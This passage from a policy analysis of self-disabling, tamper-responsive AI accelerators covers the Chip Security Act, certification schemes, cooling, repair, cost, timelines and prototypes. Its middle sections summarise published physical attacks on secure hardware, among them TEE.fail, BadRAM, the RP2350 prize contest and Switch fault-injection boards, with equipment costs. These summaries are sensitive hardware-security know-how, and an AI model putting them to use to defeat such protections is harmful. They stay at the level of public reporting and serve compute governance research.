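Huizenga's text says only that it does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, which is not a ban. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backs the bill, overstates this by claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Another part of the text tells the Secretary to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and allows the Secretary to require some of them later. Lawyers could disagree about whether that power extends to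 an off-switch.

The study would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale and examine whether the method creates new vulnerabilities. An earlier version of the bill, which worried critics more, would have had the Commerce Department assess mechanisms that reduce a chip's performance or shut it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

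The industry has also questioned whether even location tracking would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The dispute is about locating chips, so it provides little evidence on whether self-destruction is practical.

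The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but its prospects were good. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. The defence bill had not yet been released, and Congress still had to pass it.

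Huizenga's text also allows for the possibility that buyers will choose foreign chips instead. The Secretary could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and if foreign chips without such mechanisms were available in sufficient volume.

### Open designs and shared control

Under a treaty, publishing the design could reassure foreign buyers, because any government could then check that the tamper response has no remote trigger. This is compatible with the strict requirement as long as the protection does not depend on secrecy, but some of it might. Petrie suggests hiding the check among a chip's billions of transistors, and a published layout would show an attacker where to cut. Showing the layout only to treaty partners would not solve the problem, because the state that most wants to look for a backdoor may also be the one most likely to attack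 the check. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the finished chips match the published design.

Governments could also share control over rules and licences, so that no single one could change or withhold them. Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, a thief must steal *k* keys to forge one, but *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it by refusing to sign. With five parties and three required signatures, a thief needs three keys, and any three parties can stop the chips by refusing. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but any one government can shut down every chip.

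The parties could require more signatures for some decisions than for others, for example two to renew a licence under the existing rules and four to relax those rules. No single government could then stop the chips, and a thief with two keys could keep them running but could not remove the check. However, two friendly governments could keep renewing licences under the old rules after the others had agreed on tighter ones.

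The strict requirement allows several governments to share control over rules and licences, provided the keys are safe, but the tamper response must work without their approval. An attacker with a drill may need only a fraction of a second to reach the trigger, and he can cut the network cable before he starts. If the device had to wait for approval to destroy itself, he would disable it first.

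## How protected hardware has fared against physical attack

Whether governments should want self-destructing chips matters only if the protection can stop skilled attackers who have the chip in their own laboratory. The evidence comes from certification tests, published attacks on commercial products and a public contest. None of it concerns an accelerator that disables itself, because no manufacturer sells one.

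### How FIPS 140 grades a device

The United States and Canada grade cryptographic hardware under the FIPS 140 standard. Manufacturers pay accredited laboratories to test their products, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the certificates. Utimaco (2021), a maker of security modules, summarises the physical requirements of one version of the standard, FIPS 140-2. Level 1 requires only production-grade equipment, and level 2 adds locks or tamper evidence. At level 3, the device must detect and respond to the opening of a cover or door. At level 4, an envelope that detects and responds to tampering must surround the whole device.

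The current version, FIPS 140-3, has stricter requirements at its highest level, level 4. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, a level 4 device must protect itself when voltage or temperature leaves the normal range and resist deliberately induced faults. At level 3, the manufacturer can either build in the voltage and temperature protection or have a laboratory test the device outside its normal range. Level 3 also requires seals that inspectors can tell apart, for example by a unique number.

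For level 4, testers breach the device's envelope and confirm that the device has erased its secrets. The device passes or fails against a list of requirements, and the result does not estimate how much effort a real attacker would need. Level 4 also requires only that the device erase its secrets, so a pass would not show that its checks cannot be bypassed without destroying the chip.

Certification also works poorly for hardware that needs updates. According to the certification database sec-certs, the security policy for IBM's 4770, a cryptographic server card, covers fixed configurations and does not allow firmware updates. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists one revision, about a year and a half after the first approval. A guarantee processor that received new rules every few months would repeatedly leave its certified configuration, unless its designers could separate the rules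 from the certified firmware.

### Scoring an attack under Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, measures the effort an attack takes more directly. Evaluators look for the easiest attack that works and score what it requires. The general scoring method gives up to 19 points for time, 11 for knowledge of the design, 10 for access, 9 for equipment and 8 for expertise. If the easiest attack scores 25 or more, the product gets the highest rating for resistance.

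The table scores a hypothetical team's first success in disabling the check on accelerators it owns, a later repetition by someone with the published procedure, and a different, much harder attack by a state laboratory.

| Factor | First success | Repetition from a published procedure | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to three months: 10 | Up to a week: 1 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Proficient technician: 3 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
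| Knowledge of the design | Sensitive documents: 7 | Public information: 0 | Critical documents: 11 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |
| Total | 27 | 8 | 47 |

If no easier attack existed, the chip would earn the highest rating despite the team's success. It would earn no rating once the procedure was public, because the attack would then score below 10, meaning an attacker with basic means could carry it out.

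The state's attack scores 47, but a product can earn the highest rating even if attacks scoring 25 or more would succeed against it. Evaluators therefore have no reason to look for an attack that scores 47, and would not fail the product if they found one. The certificate gives a treaty partner no assurance against a laboratory capable of such an attack.

A smartcard variant of the method also counts the specimens an attacker needs, but its highest band covers every number above 100, and the owner of 100,000 accelerators could spare thousands. The variant scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, which corresponds to the distinction between the fixed cost of a bypass and the cost per chip.

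One determined person can break a certified chip. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer, announced that he had opened an Infineon security chip and read its secrets. Infineon had certified the chip's family against attackers with high attack potential. Press reports said the work took about six months, which scores 17 points on the scale for rating an attack's difficulty. One expert adds 6 points and specialised equipment at least 4, for a total of at least 27 even if he used only public information. The certificate could have been correct even though the chip withstood him for only about half a year.

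### The devices with the highest rating

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a FIPS 140 level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no publicly reported break of any of them. Both companies publish little about how their tamper protection works. Petrie and Aarne attribute this to a common practice in hardware security, where designers rely partly on secrecy because attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography.

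IBM's 4758 card was the first product to reach level 4 under the original version of the standard. According to Tech Monitor, IBM claimed that the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme temperatures. In 2001 Michael Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted its keys anyway. They needed about 20 minutes with the card, the permissions of one authorised user, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

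But Bond and Clayton broke the card without opening its case, by exploiting a flaw in the banking software that ran on it. IBM later corrected the flaw. Their attack is the one break of an older IBM device that Petrie and Aarne mention, and it is not evidence that the enclosure was weak. It came through the device's ordinary inputs, and no enclosure can detect that kind of attack.

Private Machines has put a larger computer inside a protected enclosure. NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021) describes its ENFORCER R1 as a "Level 4 enclosure" that immediately erases the module's secrets when someone tampers with it, and sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists the overall rating as level 4. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page for business partners, goes further and promotes the ENFORCER SRX1 as a certified server whose data and computation are out of reach "even with physical access and even when compelled".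 This is the closest commercial precedent for a sealed AI server. However, a level 4 certificate shows only that the device passed its tests, which doesn't prove that nobody can ever get in.

Even a level 4 certificate can leave out important attacks. IBM's 4770 reached level 4 in every area that the laboratory graded, but its certificate lists "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, that heading covered fault injection and side-channel measurement. IBM may have defended the card well against both, but the certificate is no evidence that it did. A level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-3 would be better evidence of protection against induced faults, because the standard now requires it at that level.

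Many of the older certificates have also expired. NIST's *Certificate #3164* shows that IBM's 4767, another level 4 card, moved to the historical list "due to sunsetting". The certificates for the 4770 and its predecessor, the 4769, were both due to expire on 21 September 2026, according to NIST and sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module*. NIST advises federal agencies not to buy historical products, but lets them decide whether to keep using the ones they have. Expiry is administrative and does not mean that anyone has broken the device.

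On 4 December 2026, NIST listed 771 active certificates. None named the 4769 or 4770, although two hardware entries had no name. The list included the ENFORCER R2, a newer Private Machines product that NIST approved on 9 November, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator, approved on 28 July. The list does not give security levels, and a device can be certified at level 1 with no special physical protection. The entries therefore do not show that the R2 matches the R1's rating or that the H100 resists tampering.

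Certification is slow compared with how quickly AI hardware is replaced. The ENFORCER R2 was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, so approval took at least 14 months. An accelerator with a three-year working life, installed at the start of such a wait, would spend more than a third of that life unapproved.

### AI servers without a sealed enclosure

Today's AI servers rely on a different kind of protection, called confidential computing. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for whole virtual machines. The processor can also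 sign a statement, called an attestation, that lets a remote customer verify what is running.

Nvidia brought confidential computing to its accelerators with the H100 in 2023. The H100 encrypts data traveling between it and the main processor, and lets a customer verify that it is genuine and running in its protected mode. It does not encrypt its own memory, which is harder to reach because it sits in the same package as the chip. Nvidia designed these features to protect customers from other people's software and from a prying cloud operator. Its threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as those a failure-analysis laboratory could carry out.

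Cloud companies adopted confidential computing quickly. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all promoted it for AI in 2024, and Google announced clusters of protected H100s in May 2025. RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disproved that claim before the year ended, when they published an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that equipment costing less than $1,000 let them observe all the memory traffic in a modern server. They extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's protections, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Earlier estimates had put the cost of equipment for this kind of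 attack at around $170,000, so any bypass cost calculated from that figure would have been too high by a factor of at least 170.

The researchers could use the attestation keys they had taken from the main processor to run AI workloads outside the protected environment while still passing Nvidia's checks, so they did not need to break into the accelerator. If governments relied on such attestations to verify a treaty, an owner could use the same weakness to make an unprotected computation look protected. The attack is weaker evidence about enforcement, because the H100's confidential computing was never designed to stop its owner from running a forbidden workload.

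TEE.fail followed two similar attacks by a few weeks, and an even cheaper one had appeared the year before.

| Attack | Year | Type of server memory | Protection broken | Approximate equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | DDR4 and DDR5 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | $50 |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

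SGX is an older Intel technology that protects individual programs instead of virtual machines. The costs cover only equipment, not the researchers' time, which was probably worth far more.

AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware update, which Battering RAM then circumvented. Neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, according to SC Media, because both companies exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. That position is reasonable for a cloud provider that keeps strangers out of its building, but it does not help when the person who controls the building has a reason to cheat.

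The attacks provide little evidence about how well a sealed enclosure would work. TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, as SecurityWeek notes, and a level 4 envelope around the processor and memory would obstruct the attack. If anything, the attacks strengthen the case for an enclosure by showing how cheaply people can break memory encryption without one.

An enclosure would not have prevented every failure of these products. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure method to verify updates to their microcode, the instructions that control a processor at its lowest level. According to the Unmitigated Risk timeline, an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP. The attacker needed high-level access to the system but did not have to touch the hardware. FlexHEG would use the same general kind of signature check whenever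 its rules changed.

### A prize for breaking a chip

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British company best known for small, cheap computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret it had stored in the antifuse memory of its RP2350 chip. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a simple processor for controlling other devices, and costs about a dollar. It has secure boot and circuits that detect attempts to disturb its voltage.

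Nobody had won after a month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, it announced four winners and paid each $20,000. The chip's detectors failed to stop two winners who disturbed its power supply and a third who used a laser. The fourth winner, a team from the security company IOActive, read the memory directly with semiconductor laboratory equipment.

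Some flexHEG designs would use antifuses to destroy an accelerator's circuits, so IOActive's result is relevant to them. The team worked out the data stored in the antifuses but did not restore any of them to their original state. This is evidence against using antifuses to hide a secret that all chips share. It does not show that anyone could repair an accelerator disabled by a million antifuses, which would probably be much harder.

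The RP2350 is a poor stand-in for a level 4 device. It has no sealed enclosure, and a manufacturer can spend far more protecting a $30,000 accelerator than a one-dollar chip. The contest better shows what happens when many people have both the chip and a reason to attack it. They used such varied methods that a defence against any one of them would have left others open. The contest also let Raspberry Pi correct several of the flaws in a revised chip in 2025.

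### How much a clean record is worth

The lack of a public break is some evidence that the enclosures on IBM's cards are hard to open. Banks have used the cards for more than two decades to protect keys that criminals would value highly. If the enclosures were easy to open, somebody would probably have published a method or been caught using one.

But far fewer people have had the chance to attack these cards than to attack a one-dollar chip, because the cards are expensive and usually kept in guarded rooms. *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, by the security vendor SecureW2, describes level 4 as used almost exclusively in fields such as defence and intelligence. Owners in those fields have little reason to lend specimens to academics. An intelligence service that found a way in would keep it secret, because publishing it would lead its targets to replace their hardware.

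The number of failed attempts matters as much as the absence of successes, and nobody outside the manufacturers and intelligence services knows that number. If ten equally capable teams had each tried independently with a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about 5% of the time. Ten failures therefore could not confidently rule out a one-in-four chance of success for the next team. Three failures could not confidently rule out a chance as high as 63%. Neither calculation applies to a state that can ruin hundreds of devices and employ specialists for years, because it is not comparable to the teams that failed.

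Defenders may also be able to achieve more than the public record shows. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of US government projects that may have better protection than anything on the market.

### From one device to thousands

The published attacks on TEEs, the RP2350 and IBM's 4758 were demonstrated on small numbers of devices. The researchers had no reason to repeat them on thousands, so their results do not show the success rate or cost per device of a large operation.

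In 2020, a group called Team Xecuter began selling small circuit boards that customers or repair shops could solder into a Nintendo Switch games console. The board used fault injection, disturbing the console's processor during start-up so that it would run unauthorised software. The board's designers had to understand the attack, but installers needed only a soldering iron and some skill. Because the group sold the attack as a product, it could spread the cost of its research over every board sold.

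The Switch had no enclosure that would destroy its processor if opened. With one, every installer would have had to defeat the protection before attaching the board, and any mistake could have destroyed the processor. The episode suggests that physical attacks can spread to many devices, and that a destructive response could make this much harder if it worked reliably.

An owner could also use an attestation key stolen from one server to vouch for workloads on many others. The verifier might become suspicious if one machine appeared to be doing the work of hundreds, and could revoke the key once it detected the fraud.

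No one has published a successful attack on a level 4 enclosure, so the cost of an attack can't be estimated from a previous one. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could open one, and they may well be right, but that would not show that it could open 10,000 and keep the contents working.

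## Whether data-centre chips can carry the protection

The enclosures with the best public record protect small cryptographic cards. An accelerator is harder to seal because it gives off far more heat and operators expect to be able to repair the machine around it.

### Getting the heat out

Petrie and Aarne give a maximum power of 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 chip, and Nvidia's specifications for the later Blackwell Ultra go up to 1,400. All of that power becomes heat that has to cross the enclosure. The designer can put a thin barrier between the chip and the plate that cools it, or build a larger box around both and let air or liquid carry the heat through the wall.

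A thin barrier makes the chip hotter by

Δ*T* = *P* × *d* / (*k* × *A*)

where *P* is the heat in watts, *d* the barrier's thickness, *A* its area and *k* how well the material conducts heat. The table assumes an area of 16 square centimetres, roughly that of the B200's silicon, and typical values for each material. The plastic film is as thick as the envelope that Garb and colleagues studied.

| Barrier | Extra heating at 10 watts | Extra heating at 1,200 watts |
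|---|---|---|
| Plastic film, 0.3 mm | 9 °C | 1,125 °C |
| Heat-conducting film, 0.1 mm | 0.1 °C | 15 °C |
| Ceramic sheet, 0.3 mm | 0.01 °C | 1.3 °C |

A 10-watt security processor could work behind the plastic film, but an accelerator would burn out. In theory, ceramic conducts heat well enough, but every joint between layers adds some thermal resistance, and the ceramic sheet would also have to contain a fine sensing mesh.

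A thin barrier leaves almost no distance between the sensor and the chip. A tool moving at 100 millimetres per second crosses 0.3 millimetres in 3 milliseconds, but even fast active sensing would take about 11 milliseconds to detect the tool and destroy the chip, under the assumptions used earlier. The barrier also sits where the temperature changes most, which makes it harder to distinguish heat from an attack. A heat sink could instead touch the chip through a metal post that passes through a hole in the mesh. This would solve the heat problem but leave an area without sensors directly above the chip, where an attacker could drill through the post.

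A larger box gives the sensors more time but needs openings for the coolant. If the air can warm by 20 °C, removing 1,200 watts takes about 50 litres of air per second. At 5 metres per second, that requires an inlet of about 100 square centimetres and an outlet of the same size. Water that warms by the same amount can remove the heat at less than a litre per minute, through a pipe about 4 millimetres wide.

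Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the box, and monitoring the foam's shape with a radio sensor. A simpler version is already on sale in a cryptographic appliance called the nShield Connect. According to its manual, Entrust's *Physical Security*, baffles behind the vents stop anyone from pushing objects inside. However, the appliance's FIPS 140-2 level 3 certificate covers a smaller module within it, so the certificate provides little evidence of how well the baffles work.

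For liquid cooling, Petrie and Aarne propose either running the pipes through the enclosure wall, perhaps with a similar protective layer, or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure. This liquid would pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, and nothing would flow in or out. The closed loop removes the opening that an attacker could use to insert a tool, but it needs a pump, and nobody could replace it without breaking the seal.

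Data centres are already moving towards liquid cooling for reasons unrelated to protecting chips. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, needs it because the chips are packed closely, which keeps the cables between them short. Liquid cooling makes new hardware easier to enclose than the air-cooled servers already in use. The schemes for cooling enclosed chips are still proposals, but heat itself does not rule out an enclosure.

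### Repairs inside a sealed box

Operators normally open a server when a part fails. If opening it destroys the accelerators, they have to keep using the faulty server or throw it away.

Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models gives a rough idea of how often faults occur. During 54 days of training on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, Meta counted 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected. It traced about 78% of the unexpected ones, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The yearly rate per accelerator is therefore

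327 / 16,000 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.14

Most of these faults would not require anyone to open the enclosure. The count includes faults in network switches and cables, which would usually be outside the enclosure, and a single failing part may have interrupted the run more than once. Many memory errors go away after a restart. Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days because its software handled the rest, though technicians may have repaired some machines later. But the count leaves out faults that did not stop the run, such as a failed fan in a server with other working fans.

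Nobody has published the share of faults that would require opening a sealed unit, so the last two columns of the table are based on an illustrative assumption of one in ten.

| Accelerators in the sealed unit | Hardware faults per year, at Meta's rate | Faults per year that need the unit opened | Chance of at least one such fault in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 28% |
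| 72 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 95% |

An operator could accept losing 4% of individually sealed accelerators over three years, but not scrapping nearly every 72-accelerator rack because of a single fault in each.

Spare capacity is one remedy. Petrie and Aarne compare it to the extra memory in solid-state drives, which replaces regions that wear out. In the example above, if each serious fault disables one accelerator, a rack would lose about three in three years. With six spares, it would have about a 97% chance of still having 72 working accelerators at the end. An operator who could open the rack would still have to buy about three replacements, so sealing it adds the cost of the other three spares, or about 4%.

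The result depends heavily on the assumed share of faults that permanently disable an accelerator. If every hardware fault did so, at Meta's fault rate, the rack would need about 39 spares for similar confidence. Petrie and Aarne name the actual frequency of maintenance, and how far operators could reduce it, as one of the main uncertainties about integrating flexHEG into data centres.

Spare accelerators also do not help when a shared part fails, such as the rack's power supply or a pump. Designers could put those parts outside the enclosure where possible, or duplicate them inside. The effect of a dead accelerator also depends on the network. In an NVL72, the accelerators connect through central switches, so software can work around a dead one fairly easily. Google connects its accelerators, called TPUs, in a grid, where one failed chip can block a route that others use.

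### Chip, board, rack or building

The size of the enclosure affects both cooling and repairs, as well as who can build it.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain, and attackers need very precise tools | Heat has to cross a thin barrier |
| Board or tray | It has room for sensors and pipes, and a third party might be able to add it | One fault can put several accelerators out of use |
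| Rack | It can use standard dimensions and needs little redesign of the boards | One breach exposes dozens of accelerators |
| Building | Guards, locks and cameras already exist | Staff need to enter, so entry cannot trigger destruction |

A larger boundary is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it has more surface to defend. Covering a rack 2.2 metres high, 0.6 metres wide and 1.1 metres deep with a mesh as fine as the one Garb and colleagues studied would take about 44 kilometres of track per layer. A box 30 centimetres square and 5 centimetres high would need about 1.2 kilometres. A rack would probably need a coarser mesh, or radio sensing, which has the blind spots that Staat and colleagues found.

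A smaller boundary has a different drawback, because everything that leaves the enclosure must be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can exchange up to 900 billion bytes per second with nearby accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Encrypting all of that traffic would therefore take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting traffic on the slower PCIe connection to the rest of the data centre would take only 0.5%, while encrypting traffic between the processor and its main memory would take 11%.

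These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could do the work more efficiently. Even so, the estimates support keeping the processor and its memory in the same enclosure. If the rack were sealed, the NVLink traffic inside could stay unencrypted, but anyone who got into the rack could then read that traffic.

A board or small tray looks like the most practical place for a first enclosure that destroys its contents. A liquid pipe can be narrow, the sensors have some distance in which to detect an intrusion, and a fault does not put 72 accelerators at risk. Locks and cameras around the building could make it harder for an attacker to bring in tools, without having to meet the strict requirement themselves.

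### The price

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require flexHEG, and 20% with high-level political support. For a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $300–$600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively.

The earlier examples use up much of the 5% even without the cost of an enclosure. A sealed rack would need about 4% more accelerators as spares and would use 0.5% of its computing power to encrypt traffic leaving the rack. Individually sealed accelerators would need no internal spares but could lose about 3.5% of their computing power to encryption. These percentages do not translate directly into shares of a data centre's total cost, which also includes the building and power supply, but they suggest that a 1–2% limit would be very hard to meet.

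The destructive part could be cheap by comparison. The commercial detonators that Mehmet tested cost about $9 each, excluding a sensor, a safe container and permits. Sensors, cooling, spares and the extra space for an enclosure would probably cost more.

Manufacturers may accept a higher cost if protected chips are easier to export. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends that the US Commerce Department define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. A company could then recover the cost from sales it would otherwise lose. This would work only if foreign customers would still buy a chip that could disable itself, and the reaction in China to Nvidia's H20 suggests that some would not.

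### Years to replace the chips in use

Building the protection into the accelerator is the most secure option, but also the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI, for the new generation to make older chips obsolete for frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start serious work. If that work began in January 2027, the changeover would finish between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

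Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEG would be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but replacing the older chips would take longer. Even on the shortest estimate, manufacturers would have had to start by about spring 2024 to finish replacing them by the end of 2027, and the memo proposing flexHEG did not appear until August 2024.

Chips sold before the changeover would keep working without the protection. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had the protection, unprotected chips would provide half of all computing power after ten months and about 8% after three years. They could still do as much computing as before, which by then might be too little to compete at the frontier but enough to run a stolen model. If growth slowed, the old chips would remain important for longer.

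Retrofitting existing accelerators could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne think the best candidate is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Because data already passes through it, a modified version could monitor and block traffic. Plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot instead would disturb the server less but make it easier for an attacker to feed the processor false readings. Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years if integration proves straightforward. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one version of flexHEG in November 2024. They thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips.

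A retrofit that meets the strict requirement is harder, because it also needs an enclosure and a way other than antifuses to destroy a chip that was not designed to be destroyed. Large cloud companies would also have to replace network hardware that many of them have customised.

Retrofitting also requires the owner's cooperation. CNAS describes a smuggler who bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. Nobody can retrofit chips whose location is unknown, and even when it is known, an owner who plans to break the rules will not volunteer the chips for retrofitting.

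### Prototypes so far

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted that a coordinated effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. The target was level 7 on the technology readiness scale, which normally means a prototype that works in its real operating environment. By late 2026, no one appears to have publicly demonstrated an accelerator with a guarantee processor, a sealed enclosure and a working destructive response, let alone one that had survived independent attacks.

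The effort had much less money than its designers thought it needed. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), the funders expected to distribute $4.1 million in total. The largest recommended grant to a single project was $1.229 million for Amodo Design, an engineering company. TamperSec, which works on enclosures for AI hardware, was to receive $461,000. Two projects at the company Earendil were to share about $1.34 million, and most of the rest was for universities. The fund warned that some of these recommended grants might not go ahead.

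The following year, Petrie and Aarne published a roadmap for a working system, with backing from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They called for $10 million to $100 million in funding. Their estimates for the four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, excluding the work of combining the results. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, $4.1 million would pay for about 16 person-years.

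Even the full roadmap would not produce a device that met the strict requirement, because it aims for a tamper-evident enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt one from existing methods in 2 to 10 person-years. They say an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state might be a separate project, and suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

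Some individual parts exist. By April 2025, someone had built a flexHEG prototype that measured an accelerator's power use in detail, which could help a guarantee processor identify what the chip was doing. Mehmet's explosives trials tested another part on its own. A directory page from Protocol Labs, a technology company, describes a team that has shown prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. The page gives no test results, so it is weak evidence of how well the hardware resists attack.

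TamperSec makes a stronger claim. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that the company's enclosure prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. The same post advertised for an engineer to design and prototype hardware, which suggests development was still under way. An independent laboratory would need to test the claim on a running accelerator at full heat.

Private Machines is further ahead with conventional computers. Its sealed server, the SRX1, runs complete operating systems without changes to the software, according to CybersecTools' *Private Machines ENFORCER SRX1*. But the server erases its secrets when tampered with, and the description does not show that the same enclosure could cool a group of accelerators or permanently disable them.

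Researchers disagree about whether companies will close this gap by themselves. Petrie and Aarne gave tamper resistance a lower priority in their roadmap because they expected companies to develop it to protect their models from theft. An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the market is unlikely to produce the whole system, and certainly not in time for the next few years of data-centre construction. Its author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so the essay is more a change of emphasis within the same group than an independent assessment.

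Both could be right about different parts of the protection. A company that wants to protect its models has good reason to buy sensors, encryption and a device that erases its keys, but little reason to buy a mechanism that destroys its own accelerators if it breaks the rules. Commercial demand may therefore produce most of the enclosure but not the destructive mechanism, which distinguishes the strict requirement from ordinary security.

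IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, that would bring a prototype to readiness level 5 or 6 before industry took over. If the programme started in January 2027, it would end around the beginning of 2030, with the prototype still short of the memo's hoped-for level for the end of 2025.

Researchers are also pursuing simpler hardware. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited further work on chips that can verify and enforce rules about their own use. Cankaya (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a whole cluster, and expects that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration unit in a few months. Because the device sits outside the accelerators, it could avoid the problems of cooling and repairing sealed ones, but it could not stop an owner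 from disconnecting it and continuing to use them.
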